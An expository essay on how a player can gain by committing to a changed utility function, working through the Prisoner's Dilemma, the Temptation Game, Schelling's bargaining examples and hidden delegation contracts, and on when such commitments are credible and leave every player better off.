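# Changing one's own utility function as a commitment in games, and when it leaves every player better off

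## Games, commitments and changed utility functions

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It normally takes the participants' goals as given and works out how they would act. In a *utility-function commitment*, a player binds itself before play begins to choose its actions by a set of payoffs other than its own, though it still cares about its original goals. If the other players know of the change, they may act differently, and the player can gain more from their new behaviour than it loses by pursuing goals that aren't its own. Depending on the game, such a commitment can make every player better off, help one player and harm another, or leave all of them worse off.

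The name comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). The idea is about seventy years old and requires only elementary game theory.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

A game in *normal form* consists of the players and, for each player, a set of actions and a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. An outcome is one action from each player, and a higher number means that the player prefers it. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits John von Neumann with reducing games of many moves to this form in 1928, by treating them as a single round in which the players choose their strategies simultaneously. This reduction makes it possible to write a small game as a payoff table.

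In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to Cooperate or Defect. Player 1 picks the row, Player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's *best response* to the other player's action is the action that gives it the highest payoff. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defect is the best response in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* Cooperate, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Formally, action a strictly dominates action b for player i if uᵢ(a, c) > uᵢ(b, c) for every combination c of the other players' actions. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Player 2, and two players who maximise these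 payoffs both defect.

Sometimes an action becomes dominated only after another action has been eliminated. Suppose Player 2 got 2 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Player 2 would then do better to cooperate if Player 1 cooperates (3 against 2) and to defect if Player 1 defects (1 against 0), so neither of Player 2's actions dominates the other. Player 1's payoffs are unchanged, so Defect still dominates Cooperate for Player 1. Once we eliminate Player 1's Cooperate, Player 2 gets 1 from Defect and 0 from Cooperate, so we can eliminate Player 2's Cooperate too, which leaves only (Defect, Defect).

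Game theorists call this *iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions*. The order of deletion does not affect which actions survive. The procedure requires Player 2 to be confident that Player 1 will not play a dominated action. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) treat this as a weak assumption, but they warn that it becomes implausible if the players can make further commitments during play or meet repeatedly.

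A *Nash equilibrium*, which John Nash proposed in 1951 as a general solution for games, is a combination of choices in which no player gains by switching alone. (Defect, Defect) is the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games have several. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare or Swerve. In one version from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare) are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares at random with probability 1/6, which makes daring and swerving give the same average payoff, so neither driver has a reason to change. No action in Chicken dominates another, and the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach.

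A *Pareto improvement* leaves no player worse off, so one player's gains cannot make up for another's losses. It is *strict* if at least one player gains. A change that leaves every payoff the same is therefore a Pareto improvement, but not a strict one. (Cooperate, Cooperate) is a strict Pareto improvement on (Defect, Defect), because both players go from 1 to 3. (Defect, Cooperate) is not a Pareto improvement on (Defect, Defect), even though it raises the total from 2 to 5, because Player 2 drops from 1 to 0.

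### Two stages, two utility functions

Write *u* for a player's true utility function, the payoffs by which it judges the final outcome, and *v* for its adopted utility function, the payoffs it has bound itself to maximise. In the first stage one or more players adopt some v. In the second stage they all play, the committed players choosing by v and the rest by u. Play produces an outcome, and every player values that outcome by u. The benchmark is the *default outcome*, meaning whatever would have happened if everyone had maximised the true utility functions. A commitment is a Pareto improvement if

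uᵢ(outcome after the commitment) ≥ uᵢ(default outcome) for every player i.

Much of the difficulty of this subject comes from games like Chicken, where, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the default outcome is not easy to identify.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Player 1 uses the first stage to adopt a utility function v that equals u minus 3 points whenever Player 1 defects. Under v, defecting is worth 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating is still worth 3 and 0. Cooperate now strictly dominates, so Player 1 cooperates in the second stage. Player 2, whose utility function is unchanged, defects and gets 5. Player 1 gets 0, when it would have got 1 in the default.

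No other choice of v would have helped Player 1. Defecting is Player 2's best response to anything Player 1 might do, so Player 2 defects whatever function Player 1 adopts, and Player 1 then gets at most 1, which it would have had anyway. A player gains from its own commitment only if the commitment changes what someone else does, and in this game a lone commitment cannot do that (leaving aside programs that read one another before they act). If both players adopt the 3-point penalty, both cooperate and each gets 3 as measured by u, a strict Pareto improvement. Each would still prefer that the other had committed alone, since it would then get 5.

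The final valuation uses u because, if it used v, every game would have an improvement and the term would be meaningless. Player 1 could adopt a function worth 100 at every outcome, which would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. It might then defect, Player 2 certainly would, and Player 1 would score 100 for an outcome worth 1 to it under u. If Player 1 instead added 10 to every entry of u, every best response would stay the same, and so would play, but its score would rise by 10.

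The same choice arises in research on AI agents that can rewrite themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "hedonistic" if they value a future by the utility function they will have then, and contrasts them with agents that use their present one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes that an agent judges futures by its present utility function and proves that, in the paper's setting, the agent will not choose to change that function. It cites a similar claim by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that a self-rewriting program would change its utility function only after proving that the change was useful according to its present one.

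A utility-function commitment can pass Schmidhuber's test if other players react to it, because their new behaviour may raise u by more than the player's own distorted choices lower it. If nobody reacts, adopting v can only lead a competent player away from the choices that are best under u.

### Three ways to put another function in charge

A player can change its utility function by altering itself. A person might do this by cultivating a temper or a sense of honour, and Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that many people already appear committed in this way by their instincts about fairness and retaliation. The main practical obstacle is that other players have to be able to see the change, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, doubt that they can when the decision takes place inside a human mind. Once the change is complete, there may also be nobody left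 who holds the original utility function u. Scoring by u then means judging the outcome from the standpoint of the player who decided to change, and the later self may disagree with that judgement.

Sending a representative avoids this problem, since the player keeps its own goals and can judge the outcome by them afterwards. In the setting that Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse, a player might sign a contract that pays its representative according to a stated function of the outcome. Under the 3-point penalty above, Player 1's representative would earn more by cooperating. The contract sets a goal and lets the representative choose the action, which is sensible if the representative is the better strategist. With only two actions, a v that makes Cooperate dominant amounts to an order to cooperate. But in a larger game, a player may know what goal to give its representative without knowing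 which action would best achieve it.

The representative can also be a program with a stated objective. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, model people who enter their parameters into a learning agent and let it play for them over many rounds, as advertisers do when an automated agent competes for advertising slots on their behalf. User i has a true type sᵢ and declares some pᵢ, which may be false. In each round t the agents produce a combination of actions aᵗ, with agent i aiming to maximise uᵢ(pᵢ, aᵗ). After T rounds the user's own utility is

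Uᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ uᵢ(sᵢ, aᵗ).

The declared pᵢ determines the adopted utility function and sᵢ determines the true one, so this is the same two-stage structure, with the declarations as the first stage. Unlike in the contract, these agents learn from one another's past play, so a false declaration can influence the others even if they never see it.

### Schelling's observation

The economist Thomas Schelling was the first to emphasize that a player can gain by restricting its own choices. By his own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he had not read. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he expressed it as the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

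His example there is a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

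The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). In the book, Schelling gave the general form, in which a threat, promise or commitment usually amounts to visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs in the table. The 3-point penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such reduction. Adopted utility functions are more general because v may raise payoffs as well as lower them. Myerson regards the book as the link between Nash's early work and the noncooperative game theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in the 1960s.

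Schelling also saw that a player can get the same effect by choosing an agent whose motives differ from the player's own. He mentions using thugs to collect extortion money, and he gives an example in a table where Column moves first and Row second. Each cell shows Row's payoff, then Column's, then in parentheses what a third party would receive as a by-product.

| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
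| **ii** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

If Row keeps its move, it will answer I with i and II with ii. Column can work this out, so it compares 3 from I with 5 from II and plays II, which leaves Row with 1. If Row instead hands its move irrevocably to the third party, who gets more from i than from ii in either column, Column can count on i. It then compares 3 from I with 2 from II and plays I, which gives Row 5. Even if Row had to pay the third party's 2 itself, it would keep 3. Row's payoffs here are u and the third party's are v, so Row gets a higher u by letting v govern its move.

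Column's payoff falls from 5 to 3. The buyer's bet hurts the house seller in the same way. In another of Schelling's tables, Row penalises one of its own rows, which raises its payoff from 2 to 5 and lowers Column's from 5 to 2. None of these is a Pareto improvement. At the start of the 1956 essay, Schelling sets aside the search for mutually profitable adjustments and considers only cases in which more for one side means less for the other.

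## One player's commitment in the simple Temptation Game

In Schelling's examples, the committed player gained at the other side's expense, but commitment can also help both sides. The simplest example is the Temptation Game of Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which Player 1 chooses between T (give in to temptation) and R (refrain), and Player 2 chooses between C (control) and F (free access).

| | C | F |
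|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The labels come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's story about a larger version of the game. Two robots share a resource, which Player 2's robot manages. It can control access tightly, for example by checking on the resource often, or leave access free. Player 1's robot can use the resource as Player 2 intends, or try to grab as much as possible for other purposes. Tight control makes both robots less efficient. If Player 2's robot controls access and Player 1's robot doesn't steal, they get nothing done, which is why the lower left cell contains zeros.

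### Why the default is (T, C)

Against C, Player 1 gets 1 from T and 0 from R. Against F, it gets 5 from T and 4 from R. T therefore strictly dominates R, by exactly 1 point in each column.

Player 2 has no dominant action. It prefers C if Player 1 plays T (2 against 1) and F if Player 1 plays R (4 against 0). T dominates R for Player 1, so we can delete R. Player 2 then prefers C, so we can delete F as well. Only (T, C) remains, and it gives 1 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2.

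Deleting F requires a stronger assumption than deleting R. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if we assume only that the players are rational and the game is as described, we can conclude only that nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy. That is enough to delete R. To delete F, we also need Player 2 to expect Player 1 to avoid R, though Player 2 doesn't have to be certain. If Player 2 thinks Player 1 will play R with probability q, it expects 2(1 − q) from C and (1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q from F, so C is better as long as q is below 1/5.

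Both players would prefer (R, F), which gives each of them 4. They cannot reach it just by talking, because Player 1 would get 5 by switching to T once Player 2 had left access free. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) notes that in a similar game, a player who merely states that it will play the dominated action always has an incentive to back out, and the other player anticipates this. Player 2 has no reason to leave (R, F), since F is its best response to R. The only obstacle is Player 1's preference for T, and changing Player 1's utility function can be enough to remove it.

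### The smallest bonus that works

Suppose Player 1 adopts a function v that equals its true utility function u plus a bonus of b points whenever it plays R. Player 2's payoffs stay the same, and the players now face this table:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | b, 0 | 4 + b, 4 |

R strictly dominates T if b > 1 and 4 + b > 5. These conditions are equivalent, so any bonus above 1 works and there is no smallest one. A bonus of exactly 1 isn't enough, because it makes Player 1 indifferent between its actions in both columns. (T, C) and (R, F) are then both equilibria. If Player 1 can only add whole points, it needs a bonus of 2. A penalty on T of the same size would have the same effect, because Player 1's choice depends only on the difference between the two rows.

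With a bonus of 2 for playing R, Player 1 gets 2 from R against C and 6 against F, compared with 1 and 5 from T. Player 2 can see this, so it rules out T and plays F, which gives it 4 against R, while C would give it 0. By the true utility functions, the payoffs rise from (1, 2) to (4, 4), a strict Pareto improvement.

Player 1's gain of 3 has two parts. Player 2's switch from C to F would raise Player 1's payoff from 1 to 5 if Player 1 kept playing T, but Player 1 gives up 1 of those 4 extra points by playing R instead. Player 1 gains from the commitment because Player 2 reacts to it. If Player 2 never learned of the commitment, it would keep playing C, and both players would get 0 at (R, C), which is worse for both than the default. Since Player 1 gets 4 from committing if Player 2 plays F and 0 if Player 2 plays C, its expected payoff exceeds the default of 1 only if the probability of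 F is above 1/4.

### Removing the temptation in one column only

T pays Player 1 1 more than R in both columns, so a flat bonus for R that removes the temptation in one column also removes it in the other. If the gaps differed, a flat bonus could remove the temptation in only one column. For example, if Player 1's payoff at (T, C) were 3 instead of 1, a bonus of 2 would make R better against F but not against C. If the payoff at (T, F) were 7 instead of 5, the same bonus would make R better against C but not against F. With the actual payoffs, Player 1 can still get either result by adopting a utility function that adds the bonus to only one of R's cells.

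Suppose first that Player 1 adds 2 points to its utility for (R, F) and nothing to (R, C). It now prefers R against F (6 to 5) and T against C (1 to 0). Player 2 still prefers F against R and C against T, so both (R, F) and (T, C) are equilibria. The good outcome is now possible, but the default outcome still is too, and the players face the same uncertainty as in Chicken.

In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Player 1 refrains with probability 1/5, which makes Player 2 indifferent between C and F. Player 2 plays F with probability 1/2, which makes Player 1 indifferent under v. Under the true utility functions, Player 1 averages 2.8 and Player 2 averages 1.6, so Player 2 is worse off than in the default, where it got 2.

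Now suppose that Player 1 adds the 2 points to (R, C) instead. It prefers R against C (2 to 1) and T against F (5 to 4), and the game has no pure equilibrium:

- from (T, C), Player 1 switches to R;
- from (R, C), Player 2 switches to F;
- from (R, F), Player 1 switches to T;
- from (T, F), Player 2 switches to C, which is where the cycle began.

The only equilibrium is the random one, with the same probabilities as before and the same average payoffs of 2.8 and 1.6. This commitment helps Player 1 and hurts Player 2.

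For any bonus above 1 on (R, C), Player 1 must refrain with probability 1/5 to keep Player 2 indifferent, so Player 2 averages 1.6. Player 1's average depends on how often Player 2 plays F, which rises with the bonus. With a bonus of 1.05, Player 2 plays F only once in 21 times and Player 1 averages about 0.99, so Player 1's change leaves both players worse off than in the default. With a bonus of 100, Player 2 plays F 99 times in 100 and Player 1 averages 4.76, which is more than the 4 it gets by always refraining. Player 1 therefore has a selfish reason to prefer this function to the one that helps both players, provided that Player 2 goes along with it.

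(R, F) is the only equilibrium exactly when the bonuses on (R, F) and (R, C) are both above 1, so that R strictly dominates T. If the bonus on (R, F) is below 1, Player 1 switches to T when Player 2 plays F. If it is exactly 1, Player 1 is indifferent when Player 2 plays F and may sometimes play T. If the bonus on (R, C) is 1 or less, (T, C) is still an equilibrium.

### A general condition when the default is known

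The argument for the Temptation Game carries over to any two-player game with finitely many actions, as long as we know each player's payoff in the default outcome. Let d₁ and d₂ be these payoffs, measured by the players' true utility functions, and let a be an action of Player 1.

Player 1 can always adopt a function that makes a strictly dominant. A flat bonus on a is enough if it exceeds the largest lead that any other action ever has over a:

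b > max [u₁(a′, c) − u₁(a, c)], taken over all other actions a′ of Player 1 and all actions c of Player 2.

In the Temptation Game this maximum is 1. After the commitment Player 1 plays a whatever it expects from Player 2, so Player 2 only has to find the actions c that maximise u₂(a, c). Call the set of these best responses B(a). It contains at least one action, because the game is finite. The commitment guarantees a Pareto improvement if and only if

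u₁(a, c) ≥ d₁ and u₂(a, c) ≥ d₂ for every c in B(a).

If the condition holds, both players get at least their default payoffs whichever best response Player 2 picks. This still holds if Player 2 randomises among its best responses, since an average of numbers that are all at least d₁ is also at least d₁. If the condition fails for some c in B(a), Player 2 may well play that c, and then at least one player gets less than their default payoff. The improvement is certain to be strict if, for every c in B(a), at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

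The word "every" is needed because Player 2 can have several best responses, which give Player 2 the same payoff but can give Player 1 very different ones. Suppose Player 2's payoff from (R, C) were 4 instead of 0. The default would still be (T, C), but if Player 1 refrained, Player 2 would be indifferent between C and F, and Player 1 would get 4 from one and 0 from the other. Research on commitment often avoids this problem by assuming that the player who responds breaks ties in favour of the player who committed, as Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) note in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. A Pareto improvement that depends on this assumption isn't guaranteed.

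Ties are a minor worry for commitments to a single action, though, because they require two of Player 2's payoffs to be exactly equal, and a tiny change would break the tie. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls an optimal commitment unstable if the responding player has another best response that strictly lowers the committed player's payoff. It proves that, for almost all payoff tables, the optimal commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it randomises.

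To apply the condition, we find Player 2's best responses to each of Player 1's actions and compare the resulting payoffs with d₁ and d₂. In the Temptation Game, F is the only best response to R, and the resulting payoffs (4, 4) give each player at least as much as (1, 2), so R satisfies the condition. T also satisfies it, but only because committing to T changes nothing.

A standard textbook example, which both Conitzer and Conitzer and Korzhyk use, gives a less generous result.

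| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives Player 1 a payoff 1 higher than Down in both columns, just as T beats R, and the default outcome is (Up, Left), with payoffs of (1, 1). If Player 1 changes their utility function to make Down dominant, Player 2 plays Right, and the payoffs are (2, 1). This is a strict Pareto improvement, but only Player 1 gains from it.

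The requirement on Player 2's payoff rules out some commitments, because a player can respond as well as possible to a commitment and still end up worse off than without it. In Schelling's table with the third party, Column's best response to the commitment gave it 3, when it would otherwise have had 5. The main theorem on this kind of commitment, in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), gives a guarantee only for the player who commits. If that player can also commit to random mixtures of actions, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it gets in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

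Player 2's default payoff also matters in practice. The derivation assumes that Player 2 best responds, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a committed player often can't count on this if its commitment forces an unfair payoff on the other side. Their example is the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept next to nothing, but in experiments people often split the money equally. Likewise, a Player 2 who resents being pushed from 2 down to 1.6 might play C out of spite, or might have built a reputation for doing so. In the Temptation Game with a flat bonus, Player 2 has much less reason for spite, because the commitment raises its payoff from 2 to 4 and it would have to give up all 4 points to punish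 Player 1.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any flat bonus above 2 makes Cooperate dominant for Player 1, but Player 2 still defects, just as it did after the 3-point penalty. Player 1 then gets 0, less than its default payoff of 1, so the condition fails. An unconditional preference for cooperating therefore benefits Player 2 at Player 1's expense.

In both the Temptation Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 has a dominant action, and the default outcome is worse for everyone than some other cell of the table. In the Temptation Game only Player 1 would leave the better cell, (R, F), whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player would leave (Cooperate, Cooperate). Player 1 can remove its own temptation by changing its utility function, but not Player 2's temptation. More generally, by making action a dominant, Player 1 can bring about an outcome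 (a, c) only if c is one of Player 2's best responses to a.

### The same result from committing to R or moving first

So far, Player 1 has gained nothing from adopting a new utility function that it couldn't have gained from a simpler commitment. If v makes R strictly dominant, Player 1 will play R, and that is all that matters to Player 2. Player 1 could instead have kept its true utility function and bound itself to play R. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove their result for the Temptation Game this way, by deleting T from Player 1's options and leaving all the payoffs unchanged. Without T, F strictly dominates C for Player 2, so (R, F) is the only possible outcome. They call the example trivial because Player 1 is just telling its representative which action to take.

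Game theorists call this kind of commitment a *Stackelberg commitment*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, binds itself to a strategy, and the other, the follower, responds. In the standard example, which Conitzer cites, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that can commit to its output before the other moves can do much better than if both choose simultaneously. Conitzer stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before acting.

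Player 1 can also get the same result by moving first, if Player 2 sees Player 1's action before choosing its own. We can solve this version by working backwards from the last move. If Player 1 plays T, Player 2 plays C to get 2 instead of 1, and Player 1 gets 1. If Player 1 plays R, Player 2 plays F to get 4 instead of 0, and Player 1 gets 4. Player 1 therefore plays R. It needs no bonus to do so, because it can no longer get the 5 points at (T, F) that tempted it in the simultaneous game.

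Having Player 2 move first doesn't help. Player 1 would answer either action with T, so Player 2 would get 2 from C and 1 from F. It therefore plays C, and the result is the default again. A commitment to R, or to a utility function that makes R dominant, still works. Player 2 would know that Player 1 will answer F with R, so it would choose F and get 4. The commitment therefore works whoever moves first, provided that Player 1 makes it before Player 2 acts.

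Adopting a utility function and committing to a single action have different effects when the adopted function leaves Player 1 with a choice to make. For example, with the bonus on (R, C) alone, Player 1 randomised between T and R, and no commitment to a single action would have had the same effect. A more useful example is a game in which Player 1 knows it wants to refrain but doesn't know how its representative should make a second decision.

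## What makes a changed utility function credible

In the Temptation Game, Player 2 leaves access free because it knows Player 1 now prefers to refrain. Suppose instead that Player 1 announces a bonus of 2 points for R but privately keeps its true utility function. If Player 2 believes the announcement and plays F, Player 1 plays T and gets 5, 1 more than it would have got by playing R. Player 2 gets 1, less than its default payoff of 2.

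Player 1 would make the same announcement whether or not it had changed its utility function, so the announcement alone gives Player 2 no information. Player 2 has to rely on how likely it already thought a real change was. It leaves access free if that probability is above 1/5, the same threshold as before for the chance of R. The threshold is low because leaving access free gains 4 points for Player 2 if Player 1 has really changed and loses only 1 if Player 1 is lying. But whenever Player 2 trusts announcements, liars earn more than players that really changed.

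An announced change of utility function counts as a commitment only if Player 2 learns of the change before acting, the new function determines Player 1's choice, and Player 1 cannot secretly return to the old function. If any of these conditions fails, a Player 1 that never meant to change can exploit the failure.

### Seeing, binding and staying bound

If Player 2 cannot inspect Player 1's goals or contracts, Player 1 can make false claims about them without penalty. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment on such claims in which a proposer offered a responder a share of some money, and the responder could veto the split. The proposer could hand the decision to a third party, but the responder could not check whether the proposer had done so. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed that they had delegated it. Poor visibility also hurts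 a Player 1 that really has changed, because Player 2 will keep playing C if it doesn't know of the change or doesn't believe in it.

Suppose Player 1 can show Player 2 something real, such as a signed bond under which it forfeits 2 points to a third party if it plays T. The bond matters only if the third party is likely to collect. If the third party collects with probability s, Player 1 loses an average of 2s points by playing T. Since T is worth only 1 point more than R, the bond binds if s is above 1/2. If Player 1 knows that nobody will collect, it can show the same bond and still act on its old utility function.

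Using a representative raises a similar problem, because Player 1 may be able to step in at the last moment. *Commitments with Third Parties* considers a player that signs an observable and irrevocable contract with an agent before bargaining with an opponent. If all three can keep talking after the signing, the bargaining becomes three-sided, and the player never does better with the agent than it would have alone. To benefit, the player has to cut off its own contact with the agent or prevent contact between the agent and the opponent.

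People don't always make a binding commitment when they can. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), responders could credibly commit to rejecting proposals before bargaining began. They used this option, but less than theory predicts.

Finally, a visible and enforceable contract can still fail if the people who signed it can replace it. Suppose Player 1 signs a contract that pays its representative for playing R, and shows the contract to Player 2. Player 1 and the representative then secretly sign a second contract that pays slightly more for playing T. Against F, Player 1 gains 1 when the representative plays T instead of R, which covers the extra pay, so both sign willingly. Player 2 would object if it knew about the second contract.

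These problems affect self-modification and contracts differently. A player that has really altered itself has no wish to play T and no wish to restore its old goals, since it would judge either step by its new utility function. Its difficulty lies in proving the change to others. A contract is much easier to show, but the player behind it still prefers T and will look for a way out. (Programs that can read one another's source code are in a better position on both counts, and some commitments can be checked only after play.)

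### Hidden contracts in simultaneous games

Outsiders cannot see most contracts between a player and its representative. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether such a contract can still commit the player who signs it, and concluded that under certain conditions the contract cannot change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes.

If Player 2 knows that Player 1 has hired a representative but can't see the contract, Player 2 has to choose the same action, c, whatever the contract says. Player 1 can then treat c as fixed when writing the contract, so it gives the representative an incentive to play whichever action is best against c by Player 1's true utility function. Player 2 can work this out and plays a best response to that action. The two actions are therefore best responses to each other under the true payoffs, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Hiring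 also doesn't eliminate any of the original equilibria, because Player 1 can always write a contract under which the representative's pay rises with Player 1's true payoff.

In the Temptation Game, Player 1 gets 1 more from T than from R whatever Player 2 does, so it will always choose T in a hidden contract. If Player 1 shows Player 2 a contract for R but could have signed another one in private, Player 2 should ignore the contract it sees and play C. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, conclude more generally that hidden contracts do not change the outcome of simultaneous games that have only one Nash equilibrium. These include both the Temptation Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

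Katz's conditions are fairly demanding, though. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard and sharing risk with it, and that the player and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, clauses that the player wrote only to motivate or insure its agent may commit the agent as a side effect.

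For example, suppose that grabbing the resource in the Temptation Game takes work. Player 1 wouldn't mind doing this work, but its representative will do it only for 2 extra points of pay. After this payment, T gives Player 1 −1 against C and 3 against F, while R still gives 0 and 4, so Player 1 now wants its representative to refrain. Player 2 knows that the representative dislikes the work, so it can infer this without seeing the contract, and it plays F. This requires that Player 1 cannot grab the resource itself.

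Contracts may also leak. Suppose that Player 2 sees the contract with probability r and that Player 1 doesn't know in advance whether it will. If Player 2 sees a contract for R, it plays F and Player 1 gets 4. If it sees a contract for T, it plays C and Player 1 gets 1. When the contract stays hidden, R costs Player 1 1 point compared with T, whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 therefore prefers the contract for R if

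3r > 1 − r, that is, if r > 1/4.

Above this threshold, Player 2 can expect a contract for R even when it can't see the contract, so it always plays F and both players get 4. Below the threshold, Player 1 writes a contract for T, and the players are back at the default. Player 2 therefore needs to see the contract more than occasionally, but not every time, for commitment to work in this game.

### Threats can work in secret, promises cannot

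Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which a player benefits from delegating even though nobody else can observe the delegation and the player could have played the game directly. The benefit depends on factors including the probability of being observed, the possibility of repetition, and whether the delegation is "incentive" or "instructive". As Koçkesen and Ok explain the distinction, the player ties the delegate's pay to results in incentive delegation and gives the delegate a strategy to follow in instructive delegation.

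This is consistent with Katz, because he counted Nash equilibria and ignored the order of moves. When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out if the moment came. Game theorists usually discard these and keep the *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which every player's plan is optimal from every point onwards, including points that play never reaches. Hidden contracts can make some of the discarded equilibria believable.

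Koçkesen and Ok show this with a small version of the Ultimatum Game. A proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for itself will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer offers low. The proposer would do better to offer high if it believed the responder would refuse a low offer, but a threat to refuse isn't credible because the responder would lose $1 by carrying it out.

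Suppose the responder can hire a delegate, which costs c to arrange and a further δ in pay, with c + δ below $4. A "tough" contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and a "weak" contract pays it for accepting either. If the proposer can see that the contract is tough, it offers high. If it can see only that the responder has hired someone, and believes the contract is tough with probability t, it expects 5(1 − t) from a low offer and 1 from a high offer, so it offers high if t is above 4/5.

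This game has two types of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because a proposer that met a delegate would put the chance of a weak contract at 1/5 or more and would offer low often enough to make hiring a waste of money. In the other, the responder hires a delegate whose contract is tough with probability at least 4/5, and the proposer offers high. The responder then has no reason to secretly soften the contract, since the delegate never has to refuse anything. In the Temptation Game, by contrast, Player 1's commitment requires it to play R every time, which loses it 1 point. More generally, a player with a hidden contract loses nothing by keeping a threat that works, because the threat is never carried out, but would rather break a promise, because a promise that works has to be kept.

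This means that in the version of the Temptation Game where Player 2 moves first, Player 1 can use a hidden contract to extort Player 2 but not to reassure it. With a visible commitment to R, both players get 4. With a hidden contract, Player 2 can't rely on Player 1 to answer free access (F) with R, because Player 1 would secretly tell its representative to take the 5 points from T. But Player 1 can hire a representative to answer controlled access (C) with R and F with T. Player 2 would then get 0 from C and 1 from F, so it plays F. Player 1 gets 5 without having to carry out its threat to answer C with R, and Player 2 gets less than its default payoff.

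Hidden threats can also protect cooperation. Suppose Player 1 can stay out, which gives each player 1, or come in. If it comes in, Player 2 can share, which gives each player 3, or grab. After a grab, Player 1 can concede, with 0 for itself and 5 for Player 2, or retaliate, with −1 for itself and 0 for Player 2. If Player 1 plays for itself, it would concede to a grab. Player 2 would therefore grab, so Player 1 stays out. If Player 1 instead plays through a representative that Player 2 expects to retaliate, Player 2 shares and both get 3. Player 1 has no reason to remove the retaliation clause in private. As long as the representative costs less than 2, the contract is a strict Pareto improvement even though Player 2 never sees it.

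Koçkesen and Ok prove a general result of this type for finite two-player games in which the players take turns and see every earlier move. They assume that the original game has a single subgame perfect outcome, that only one player can hire a delegate, that the other can see whether it has done so, and that nobody rewrites the contract once play starts. If hiring is cheap enough, the player that can delegate can get its payoff from any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the other player acts optimally at every point, as long as that payoff is at least as high as its subgame perfect payoff. It can get no other payoffs.

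That theorem shows what is possible, but the equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody is also possible. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this equilibrium is unreasonable. A responder that hired a weak delegate would get $1 minus the cost of hiring, which is worse than playing for itself, so a proposer that meets a delegate should infer that the contract is tough. Interpreting an unexpected move as part of a sensible plan is called *forward induction*. They build a version of it into a stricter definition of equilibrium and show that, under this definition, a player always delegates when hiring is cheap enough and some reachable outcome is better for that player than the subgame perfect one.

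Koçkesen and Ok admit that a surprised proposer could also treat the hiring as a mistake, though they find this implausible for a decision that takes money and deliberation. The experimental evidence is not very encouraging. In an ultimatum experiment, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001, *Strategic Delegation*) found that unobserved delegation by the responder lowered its share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok object that the experimenters defined contracts differently and that the delegating player had no option to play without a delegate. If the responder has no choice about hiring, the proposer can't infer anything from the hiring. This seems a fair reply, but it leaves their prediction untested. They also mention an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, who found only mixed support for forward induction.

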